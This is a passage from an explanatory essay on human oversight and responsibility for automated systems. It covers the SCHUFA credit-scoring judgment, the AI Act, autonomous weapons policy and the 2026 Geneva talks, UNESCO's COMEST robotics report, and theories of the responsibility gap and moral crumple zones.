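In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a harder case, in which one company calculated a score and another made the decision. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a lender refused a man consumer credit because of his SCHUFA score, and he asked for information about the logic behind the score and for data to be erased. The dispute went to an administrative court in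 Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

SCHUFA argued that calculating the score was not automated decision-making, because any harm to the consumer came from the independent decision of whoever used the score. The Court disagreed, National Law Review reports. It held that the calculation does count if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Otherwise the consumer might get no explanation. The agency would not owe him one because it had not refused the loan, and the bank might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

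The Court did not set a percentage for "draws strongly". The SCHUFA case was fairly clear because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. A bank that refused 70% of applicants with low scores after asking them for more documents would be harder to classify. The question is how much the loan officer relied on the score. A high rate of agreement should not decide this by itself, since a careful officer may examine every file and still usually reach the same result as an accurate score.

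After the CJEU's judgment, it is harder to avoid Article 22 by putting a second organisation between the software and the person affected. The judgment did not ban credit scores, and the CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law contained a valid exception.

The GDPR may soon change. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on their position on simplifying the data protection rules (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the European Parliament has yet to adopt its own position, and negotiations over the final wording will follow.

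### Human judgment and human control over weapons

The US Department of Defense set out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without approving each target.

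The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. Some human-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt from this review. The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon outright. It is an internal policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress or other countries.

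The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC has asked states for a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts all others. Since 2021 it has proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation, and on its use where civilians are present. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

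A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles could be acceptable under both the ICRC's approach and the American directive, because it attacks objects and operates for a limited time in a limited area. The ICRC would ban a sentry gun that fires by itself at anyone who enters a border zone, even if the gun made few mistakes. Under the American directive, officials could approve the sentry gun if they were satisfied with the tests, the legal review and the commander's role.

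Existing international humanitarian law applies to both guns. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These rules limit attacks, but they do not specify when a person must approve a target or whether anyone must be able to stop the weapon.

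### How the Geneva talks ended

States have discussed an agreement on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (UN, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript.

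The experts' drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American term with the one that campaigners prefer. The disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will reported that, in talks before the group's March 2026 session, one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and any system that did not allow for such control. Some participants complained that the text no longer included earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability.

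The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. A binding protocol therefore remains possible, but the conference created no new duty for armies.

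Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* points out that the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

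The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both assessments are defensible. The experts have a mandate to develop an instrument for the first time, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding one by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations. Those states could try to write a treaty outside the convention, but it would not bind countries that refused to join.

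### Where a nominal overseer would be enough

The table compares who must be in control under each text, at what moment, with what powers, and how anyone checks compliance:

| Test | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 | US Directive 3000.09 | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | Competent, trained people whom the deployer assigns | A person with authority to change the decision | Commanders and operators | The weapon's users |
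| When? | While the system is in use; for biometric matches, usually before anyone acts on them | Before the decision, or afterwards on request under some exceptions | When planning and ordering the weapon's use, but not necessarily for each target | Before use, by setting limits, and during use |
| With what powers? | To understand, override and stop the system | To reach a different decision | To decide how, where and why to use the weapon | To limit targets, area and time, and to switch the weapon off |
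| Who checks? | Often the provider first, then national authorities | Data protection authorities and courts | Senior officials of the same department | Nobody yet, because there is no treaty |

Suppose a bank employee reviews 240 loan applications in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes. She has taken a course on the scoring system, and her screen shows the main factors behind each score. She may override the scores but never does in a year. Under the AI Act, the bank could claim she has every ability listed in Article 14 and every quality that Article 26 requires. An inspector who objected would have to show that her oversight was not effective or that she lacked support.

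The same employee would probably not be enough under the GDPR. If she always follows the score, her approval is a token gesture and the bank's decision is still solely automated. The GDPR is stricter here because it considers what she contributes to the decision, while the AI Act's list describes what she is able to do. However, if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, the bank could remove her and provide human review only when a rejected applicant complains.

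Someone who oversees a weapon in name only could also satisfy the American directive. A commander might order an attack after reading a one-page summary of how the weapon chooses its targets, and the department itself would decide whether that was an appropriate level of judgment. Testing and senior review make this less likely, but they happen long before the attack. The ICRC's proposed bans avoid this weakness because a weapon that targets people would be illegal whoever supervised it. Its proposed limits on where and for how long a weapon can operate would also protect civilians from an inattentive operator.

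None of these texts requires an organisation to measure how many errors its overseers catch, although Green wanted similar evidence from public agencies. The AI Act's unfinished standards could fill this gap by requiring tests with planted errors and setting a maximum workload. But if a standard on oversight required only a training course and an override button, a provider that followed it would be presumed to comply, and an authority would find it harder to object to the employee who approves 240 applications a day.

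## What does the UNESCO 2017 report say about robots and responsibility?

In September 2017, COMEST adopted a report on robotics ethics that named five parties, none of them the robot itself, who may have to answer for what a robot does. The EU's AI Act, passed years later, gives most of its duties to two parties, the provider and the deployer.

This account is second-hand and relies mostly on three sources. Finney (2019), a physicist who took part in the commission's work, summarised the report for the journal *Responsible Science*. British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics* is a short notice from the British branch of Pugwash, an international scientists' organisation that works for disarmament. Alliance VITA, a French association that campaigns on bioethics, quotes several passages. Finney and Pugwash both contributed to the report, so they are well informed but not neutral,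 and Alliance VITA chose which passages to quote.

### An advisory commission

UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) describes COMEST as an advisory body of independent experts from several disciplines. Gènéthique, a French bioethics news service, says COMEST has 18 members, who serve four-year terms and have backgrounds including science, philosophy, religion and politics. They formulate ethical principles to give decision-makers criteria other than economic ones. Their reports are advisory, so states are not required to follow them.

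The report on robots began as a Pugwash initiative. Pugwash's president is automatically a member of COMEST, and Finney deputised for Ambassador Dhanapala on the commission from 2012 to 2017. The commission studied robots in civilian life as well as weapons. According to Gènéthique, it intended its ethical framework to be used at every level, from engineers' codes of conduct to international conventions.

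Finney lists the framework's values as human dignity, privacy, doing no harm, responsibility, beneficence, justice, and the interdependence of humans, animals and the environment. He includes liability, transparency and accountability under responsibility. Altiorem's *Report of COMEST on robotics ethics*, a summary in an online library on sustainable finance, also recommends that organisations introduce new robots openly and on a small scale, and evaluate how they affect people's practices and values before using them more widely. A hospital, for example, would try a pharmacy robot on one ward first and ask the nurses what had changed. The summary also recommends that everyone training to design or manufacture robots study ethics.

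### Deterministic and cognitive robots

COMEST divided robots into two kinds. A deterministic robot is controlled by a set of algorithms, and people can predict its actions. A cognitive robot learns from experience, from human teachers and potentially on its own, and can make decisions its programmers could not predict. The pharmacy robot that runs on fixed rules is deterministic, and the one that learns from the hospital's past orders is cognitive.

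Finney concludes from this division that responsibility for a deterministic robot's actions is clear, because its program determines what it does, and that the law can deal with most of the regulation. People can estimate a cognitive robot's decisions only statistically. He considers its behaviour essentially random and potentially catastrophic in surroundings unlike those it learned in, so it is hard to assign responsibility for what it does.

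The first half of the argument has a gap, because being able to predict what a robot will do isn't enough to establish who is responsible for the result. If the fixed-rule robot's maximum dose for a children's medicine is ten times too high, anyone who reads the rule can predict the overdose, but the rule doesn't show who made the mistake. The programmer may have copied the figure from a table that the hospital supplied, a pharmacist may have typed the table, and the manufacturer may have skipped the test that would have caught the error. Still, because the overdose was predictable, somebody could have found the error beforehand, so "nobody could have known" is a poor excuse.

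Robots that run fixed programs and do not learn can also behave unpredictably outside the laboratory. Finney himself gives examples in his chapter of Parizeau and Kash's *La société robotisée* (2019). Two groups of autonomous vehicles, each following its own rules without information about the other's, could interact in ways that nobody foresaw, much as interacting computer systems have caused a stock market crash. A bullet may damage a circuit board, or someone may hide malicious code in the machine during manufacture.

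The second half of the argument gives too little weight to statistical knowledge. Suppose tests show that the learning robot packs an unsuitable substitute once in 10,000 orders, and a hospital with 1,000 orders a day puts it into service. The hospital can't tell which patient will get the wrong medicine, but it can expect one such error about every ten days. If it accepted that rate, people can reasonably ask it to justify the decision, just as they can ask a drug company about a rare side effect it knew of.

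Finney's argument is stronger for new surroundings, because the figure of one in 10,000 may not hold on a children's ward if the robot learned only from adults' orders. But "random" is the wrong word for the errors there, since the robot would probably apply patterns from adult medicine to every child and could keep repeating the same mistake. That is more dangerous than an occasional random error. It is also easier to trace to a decision, because somebody moved the robot to a ward its training did not cover.

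Other bodies had the same concern at the time. *Policy Scan and Technology Strategy Design methodology* (2018) summarises a resolution in wording that closely matches the European Parliament's (2017) resolution on robotics. The resolution found existing law insufficient for damage by robots that learn from their own experience in unforeseeable ways. It therefore called for those who develop and sell robots to accept legal liability in advance for the quality of their technology, which goes further than Finney's conclusion that responsibility is hard to assign.

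Ordinary regulation still applies to a robot that learns. *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots* points out that strict design and manufacturing standards can reduce the physical danger from a cognitive robot, as they do for other machines. Such standards don't cover conflicts between the robot's goals and those of the people around it. The learning pharmacy robot still needs a speed limit in the corridor and a drawer that doesn't crush fingers, and an inspector can check both without knowing how the robot picks substitutes. It therefore makes more sense to classify each of a robot's functions as predictable or learned than to classify the whole robot.

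*Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) would replace COMEST's division with a test of how deeply a machine has become part of people's social lives. Under this test, a care robot that elderly patients treat as a companion needs different rules from a welding arm, regardless of how either works internally. The test would also cover a simple, fully predictable robot that lonely patients had come to depend on, which COMEST's division would class as an easy case. It helps decide how much regulation a robot needs, but it doesn't identify who is responsible for the robot.

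### Five parties and two means of control

In the central passage that Alliance VITA quotes, the UNESCO 2017 report says that neither kind of robot can take ethical responsibility, "which lies with the designer, manufacturer, seller, user and the State". It concludes that "human beings should always be in the loop" and should control robots by means such as traceability and an off-switch, so that humans keep moral and legal responsibility.

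The conclusion depends on a step that the passage leaves out. If a robot can't be responsible, people must be, but it is unfair to hold people responsible for something they could not influence. They therefore need some control over the robot, and naming someone as responsible is not enough if that person can't change the outcome.

The table lists the five parties' tasks for both versions of the hospital robot. The example and the tasks are illustrative and do not come from COMEST.

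| Party | Fixed-rule robot | Learning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Writes the rules on doses, priorities and empty shelves | Chooses which records the robot learns from, and sets limits it cannot unlearn |
| Manufacturer | Builds the scale and the drawer lock, and tests each rule | Also tests the robot on cases unlike those in the records |
| Seller | Tells the hospital which medicines the rules cover | Also discloses where the robot learned and how often it erred there |
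| User | Keeps stock and dose data correct, and answers the robot's calls | Also reviews substitutes, knowing that the robot will learn from each approval |
| State | Sets safety standards and inspects the robot | Also decides whether the robot needs a new inspection after it has learned something new |

Each party has more to do when the robot can learn, but all of them still have a role. COMEST's passage also lists the same five parties for both deterministic and learning robots, which fits badly with the idea that responsibility is clear only for deterministic ones. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the two is to read the list as the parties who could be responsible, with learning making it harder to choose among them.

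Traceability means that people can reconstruct what the robot did and why. For the fixed-rule robot, the hospital only needs to keep the order, the stock levels and the version of the rules, because anyone can rerun the order with them and get the same result. For the learning robot, the hospital must also keep a copy of what the robot had learned by the day of the order. Without it, an investigator who repeated the order a month later might see the robot choose a different medicine.

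*ARC* (2026), a proposed governance scheme for autonomous robots, would also have a certified robot explain its actions afterwards. In its example, the robot reports that it took one route because another had an obstacle and it had detected a patient in apparent distress. A nurse can understand this immediately, but a robot that composes its reasons afterwards may give a plausible account that is wrong. The resolution in *Policy Scan and Technology Strategy Design methodology* asked for a "black box" that records every transaction and the logic behind it. This record is harder to read, but an investigator can check the robot's explanation against it.

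Switching off either robot prevents further deliveries but doesn't bring back a dose that a patient has already swallowed, and the hospital needs a way to open the locked drawers while the robot is off. If the learning robot has learned to pack the wrong substitute, it will do so again when someone turns it back on, unless a person corrects what it learned.

### What the list settles and leaves open

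Under this list, a hospital can't tell a patient's family that the robot decided and nobody else is answerable. The list also includes the State, which people easily overlook when they look for someone at the scene. A government that approved a learning robot without requiring any tests on children's medicines has to explain that decision, even though no official was on the ward.

The list of five parties is also imprecise. "User" could mean the hospital that bought the robot, the pharmacist who runs it, or the patient who receives the medicine. The owner may not be one of the five parties at all, for instance if a leasing company owns the robot and rents it to the hospital. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) reports three investigations in which members of groups underrepresented in robotics discussed robots meant to support people's wellbeing. One of the four questions that came out of the workshops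 was who owns the robot and its data.

A cognitive robot also has teachers, as Finney mentions, but COMEST's list doesn't include them separately. The pharmacists who approved substitutes last year taught the learning robot what to pack this year, although they thought they were only dealing with the order in front of them. Calling them users would put them on the list, but it would also make a pharmacist who left in January a user of a robot that injures someone in June.

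The list doesn't divide responsibility into shares either. Suppose the learning robot's substitute causes an allergic reaction, the damage comes to €100,000 and all five parties contributed. If each owes a fifth and the seller is bankrupt, the patient gets €80,000. If each owes the whole sum until she has been paid, she can collect €100,000 from the hospital, which then has to pursue the others. The list is consistent with both rules, so it doesn't determine who bears the loss when one party can't pay.

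The report also does not specify whether the patient should approach the hospital or the manufacturer first, or whether she must prove what went wrong or they must prove that they were careful. The burden of proof may matter most with a learning robot, because the hospital holds the log and the manufacturer holds the software. The patient has neither, so traceability helps her only if she has a right to see the record.

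*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) proposes a much simpler arrangement. Every autonomous robot would have one legal custodian, registered with an authority as car owners are, and the authority would hold that person responsible for any offence. The robot's hardware would contain a tamper-resistant cryptographic key so that people could identify it. Victims would know at once whom to approach, which is an advantage over having five candidates. But a custodian may have had no influence on a design fault, and a manufacturer would have less reason to test its robots if it knew that somebody else would always answer for them. One way to combine the two approaches would be to have the registered custodian compensate victims first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

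*Robot Evolution* also distinguishes two senses of responsibility: backward-looking, which concerns whom people can blame after something has gone wrong, and forward-looking, which concerns who should do what to keep control and reduce the risks. COMEST's list is more useful for the forward-looking sense. A hospital can use it before the robot enters service to ask each of the five parties what it will do, as in the table above, but after an injury the list only shows where to start asking who is to blame.

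### Can people always be in the loop?

Taken strictly, the phrase would require a person to approve every action in advance. That is impossible in emergency braking and often wasteful even when there is time.

COMEST probably did not mean the phrase so strictly, because neither of its two examples puts anyone in the loop in that sense. A person with an off-switch is on the loop, and a robot's actions can be traceable even when nobody is in or on the loop. The examples suggest a weaker demand that people should keep some means of controlling the robot and of finding out what it did.

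The weaker demand is workable but requires very little, since almost every machine has a switch and much software keeps a log. Finney's warning about unfamiliar surroundings would support a requirement in between, such as having a pharmacist approve every order from a ward that is new to the robot until tests show that it works adequately there.

### Armed drones and autonomous weapons

For COMEST, having a person in the loop was not enough to make a lethal robot acceptable. It objected to armed drones, which meet even the strict sense of "in the loop" when a pilot has to decide on every shot. According to Finney, COMEST concluded that states should reconsider using armed drones in conflicts, as they did with anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers. Its reasons were that the attacker kills without being in any danger, that targeted killing denies the victim a right to justice, and that killing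 from a distance violates human dignity.

Accounts of the report differ on autonomous weapons. British Pugwash reports that the recommendations include "the complete prohibition of the development and use of autonomous weapons". Finney says the overall recommendation is to retain human control over weapon systems and the use of force, for legal, ethical and military reasons. Alliance VITA quotes a more tentative statement that we have "to ask ourselves" whether to ban armed drones and autonomous weapons if we are serious about doing no harm.

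These accounts are compatible, and a long report may well contain all three positions. If an autonomous weapon is defined as one that nobody controls, banning such weapons has nearly the same effect as requiring human control. But a requirement of control would let a laboratory build a prototype, as long as no army used it unsupervised, and a complete ban would not.

The scope of a ban also depends on how it defines the banned weapons. A draft resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) starts from the Red Cross definition of a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, but excludes remote-controlled systems and automatic systems that carry out a programmed process. A ban with that exclusion would cover what COMEST calls cognitive weapons but might miss deterministic ones. An army might argue that a gun with fixed rules was merely automatic,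 even though it could kill without anyone approving the shot.

Finney's chapter for Parizeau and Kash also connects weapons to responsibility, though there he argues in his own name. He starts from the premise that people are responsible for their own actions, which is easy to apply when the person affected stands in front of them and harder when a machine comes between them. A drone's crew has a narrow view of the scene, and the signal takes between 1.5 and 4 seconds to travel, during which a civilian may walk into the target area. Finney also thinks making decisions as a team encourages crews to look for information that justifies firing.

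He considers accountability fairly clear when regular forces fly the drones, because they have training in humanitarian law and a chain of command, but much less clear when an intelligence service or a private company flies them and the government keeps the facts secret. States are supposed to review whether new weapons comply with the law, but they seldom publish the results. In these cases, people understand how the machine works and a human fires it, but responsibility is still hard to assign because outsiders can't find out who decided what. The distinction between deterministic and cognitive robots can't explain this difficulty.

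Finney's argument about surrender applies to weapons that act alone. There is no fixed list of ways to surrender, so he concludes that nobody can program a machine to respond to surrender and that a human has to judge. This shows only that fixed rules would fail. A weapon that had learned from thousands of examples might recognise most surrenders, but people could estimate its decisions only statistically, which is what he fears in cognitive robots. His two arguments are stronger together, because a weapon with fixed rules can't cope with an open battlefield and one that learns can't be relied on there.

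His objection from legitimacy applies even to a weapon that could follow all the rules. He reads humanitarian and human rights law as requiring a human to make the decision to take a life, and thinks that delegating it would deny the victim's dignity. He also extends responsibility to scientists, who he thinks need a code of ethics for how they describe their work. If a developer exaggerates what a system can do, a minister may deploy it where it isn't fit for use. The developer might be the "designer" on COMEST's list, but the harm would have come from their claims about the machine.

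Two other members of the commission wrote chapters for the same book. Tomislav Bracanović, then the commission's vice-president, wrote about the moral status of robots. Marie-Hélène Parizeau, its president from 2016 to 2019, wrote about robots as a social experiment that lacks an ethical framework.

### From robots to artificial intelligence

COMEST followed the 2017 report with a *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2019. In a passage UNESCO quotes, the study identifies the most central issues in UNESCO's fields as AI's implications for culture, education, scientific knowledge, and communication and information. It also separately discusses peace, sustainability, gender equality and the particular challenges for Africa. This widened the subject from moving machines that may injure someone to software that may affect what whole societies read and learn. It is much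 harder to identify a designer, a seller and a user for such harm, because it may come from many systems at once and have no single victim.

UNESCO's General Conference used the study as the technical basis for its decision in November 2019 to prepare a recommendation. A group of experts began drafting the text in April 2020, and the member states adopted it in 2021. The UN library's summary of the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* mentions human oversight of AI systems, transparency and fairness among its principles, so UNESCO kept its concern for human control when it moved from robots to AI. According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence key facts*, the text also emphasises who should be in control of AI and calls on governments to set up institutions and laws to govern it.

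Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* reports that the recommendation explicitly bans using AI for mass surveillance and for social scoring, in which an authority grades people on their behaviour. The UN library's summary highlights the recommendation's policy areas, which are meant to help governments turn its general principles into measures on matters such as data and the environment.

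Independent experts wrote the two COMEST documents as advice, whereas governments negotiated and adopted the Recommendation. UNESCO invites governments to apply it and to report on what they have done, generally every four years. This puts some pressure on governments that have done nothing, but states do not ratify a recommendation, and it becomes enforceable only when they pass national laws. The UK National Commission for UNESCO's *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* calls it "an internationally agreed legal text", which could wrongly suggest that it is binding. A patient injured by a pharmacy robot would still need a national law to claim compensation, and that law would have to settle who pays, in what order and on what proof.

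## Why is it hard to say who is responsible?

Being legally required to pay for an injury caused by a robot doesn't make a person deserve blame. A victim's family might find that every party on COMEST's list has a good excuse. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the harm, or several people each made a small mistake that would have been harmless alone. The family may blame the nurse who handed over the medicine because she is the only person they met. These difficulties have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

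### Knowledge and control

People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person knew or should have known the relevant facts and could have acted differently. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that when a machine learns while it works, there may be nobody who meets these conditions.

He starts with ordinary machines. The operating manual describes what a machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. If the machine works as described, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. Even a candle has a sort of unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

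Sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm. She can barely see the ground, radio signals take 20 minutes to travel between the planets, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance after other accidents without fault.

Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns from the ground it crosses. It stores a picture of each stretch with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It then misjudges a patch of ground and falls into a hole. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sensible, that the program carried it out correctly, and that the vehicle relied on pictures it took after landing.

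Similar problems could arise in an office or a home. A lift that learns a building's traffic patterns might leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but still be unable to predict this wait. A toy robot dog might learn that galloping saves its battery and run into a small child.

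The general argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they had enough knowledge of it and control over it.
2. When a machine learns during use, its behaviour depends on surroundings that its maker can neither predict nor control.
3. The operator does not gain the control that the maker loses, because no manual can specify what the machine will learn, and it may be too fast or too well informed for her to supervise.
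4. For some of the machine's actions, it is therefore unfair to blame anyone.

Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. He doesn't think people will close it by giving up learning machines, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis.

In his account, programmers lose control in stages. Someone who writes every instruction can find a mistake and correct it. The designer of a neural network cannot read what it has learned, so has to test it with examples. If the network keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date, and because it learns by trial and error, the designer has to allow some errors. These distinctions are more precise than COMEST's division of robots into deterministic and cognitive ones. A robot that finished learning before the hospital bought it falls between the two, since nobody can read its rules, although the manufacturer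 can test it thoroughly.

The second step of the argument is the weakest because a maker may know how often a machine errs without knowing when, as with Finney's cognitive robots. Matthias says in a footnote that such statistics don't help to settle responsibility because they don't rule out errors. But nobody would excuse a company that stored explosives next to a school just because it couldn't predict the day they would go off.

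One of his own examples supports this objection. He describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it report cancer when in doubt, so that it would very rarely miss a real case. A healthy patient who hears that she has cancer suffers from a kind of error that the designers foresaw and preferred to missed cancers. They may well have been right, but then their defence is that they chose well, not that they had no control.

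### Killing and the wish to punish

Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) summarises it as the claim that the principles of just war require a morally responsible agent to decide whom to kill, and that highly autonomous weapons undermine this requirement. The lack of a responsible person therefore matters more here than in Matthias's examples, such as the lost Mars vehicle, because in war it would itself count against using the weapon rather than merely being unfortunate.

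A responsibility gap may exist between a weapon and its programmers, and between the weapon and the commander who sends it out. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, from IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, points out that these gaps depend on how autonomous the weapon is. The legal scholar Neha Jain calls a robot strongly autonomous if it can act for its own reasons and in light of its own experience. A commander could say that such a robot, like a disobedient soldier, had made its own choice. That excuse is much less convincing for a weapon that only finds ways to carry out his orders. If he knew that it often mistook tractors for tanks and sent it to farmland anyway, he is responsible for that decision.

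Danaher's own argument concerns everyday robots and starts from psychology. He distinguishes between having no one to pay compensation and having no one to punish. A victim suing for negligence often has to show that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, which may be impossible if the robot learns. Legislators can solve this by imposing strict liability (liability without proof of fault), making one party liable for what another does, or paying victims from a public insurance fund. But these measures still leave no one who deserves punishment.

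Danaher argues that as robots cause more of the harm in the world, people will look for someone to punish among the robots and their makers. People tend to see an agent behind events, and in experiments they punish those who break a group's rules even when punishing leaves them worse off. They also tend to base the punishment on what the wrongdoer deserves rather than on how well it would deter others. But robots lack the moral capacities needed to deserve punishment, and their makers would deserve it only if they had intended the harm or had been reckless or grossly negligent. Often the makers will not meet any of these conditions, so people will want to punish someone when nobody deserves it. Danaher calls this a retribution gap.

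He doesn't object to the robots themselves, and the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, and that in 60 of these cases the driver deserves punishment, for instance for driving drunk. Driverless cars replace the drivers and kill 40 people a year, five of them because somebody was reckless. The number of deaths with nobody to punish falls from 40 to 35, but their share of all deaths rises from 40% to almost 90%.

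*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions whether the wish to punish deserves so much respect. It uses a debunking argument, which means it tries to undermine the intuitions behind retribution by explaining where they come from. If the argument works, societies have less reason to regret that some harms go unpunished. But people may still want to punish somebody, and a family that wants this strongly may settle on the wrong person.

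### Many hands

Responsibility was hard to assign in large organisations long before machines could learn. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which many people contribute to a harm but each does too little, or knows too little, to deserve the blame alone. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) lists the parties that could be involved in a crash of a partly automated car. A person drives it with help from the carmaker's system, which uses software from a second company and machine learning from a third. The system also relies on data from other drivers. One agency sets the technical standards, another regulates traffic and a third licenses drivers. A small mistake by any of them might cause harm only when combined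 with someone else's small mistake.

It can be hard to say who is responsible even when a robot follows fixed rules, as with the pharmacy robot whose maximum dose for a children's medicine was ten times too high. Suppose the pharmacist who typed the figure expected the manufacturer to check it. The manufacturer's tester noticed it was unusual but assumed the hospital knew its patients. The manager who approved the robot saw two signatures and did not ask what either person had checked. Any of them could have prevented the overdose, and each had some reason to rely on the others.

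This differs from the gap that Matthias describes, because the knowledge existed but nobody had put it together. A useful test is to ask whether the parties would have seen the danger if they had shared everything they knew the day before the accident. If so, the problem is one of many hands, and the hospital can reduce it by giving one person the job of asking everyone else what they know. If not, they would have needed more tests, tighter limits on the robot, or an agreement about who would pay for unforeseen harm.

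Learning machines can make the problem of many hands worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that in public agencies, programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors, now have much of the discretion that case officers once had. Even when no machine learning is involved, a citizen with a wrong entry in her file may have trouble finding out who made it, because several agencies have copied and added to the data.

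### Blame falls on the nearest person

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that, in practice, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

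Her first case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A blocked pipe led to an automatic shutdown. A relief valve then opened as it should but failed to close again, and cooling water drained away. Workers had left some other valves shut after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room indicated this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generators and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

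Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. The operators made a serious mistake, but other people had designed the displays, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the blocked pipe and chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the automatic system handed primary control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the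 water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

Much of the press coverage focused on the pilots, though Airbus had already begun to replace sensors of that type on other aircraft. Autopilot certification also directs attention to the pilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

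Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the public blamed the manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because the news came out slowly, after months of inquiries, and partly because the technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. An operator is therefore probably most at risk of unfair blame in the first days after a dramatic accident. Within days of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

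A few famous accidents can't establish how often operators take the blame for others. People can also disagree about how much blame the operators deserved, since the pilots of Flight 447 could have recovered the aircraft with a standard manoeuvre. Elish's argument is more convincing as a claim that operators get too large a share of the blame than as a claim that they deserve none. That raises the question of whether anyone can calculate such shares.

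### A measure of how decisive an act was

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to give each cause of an outcome a number between 0 and 1. In *Responsibility and Blame*, they define the degree of responsibility of an act as

1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. An act that was not a cause of the outcome gets 0.

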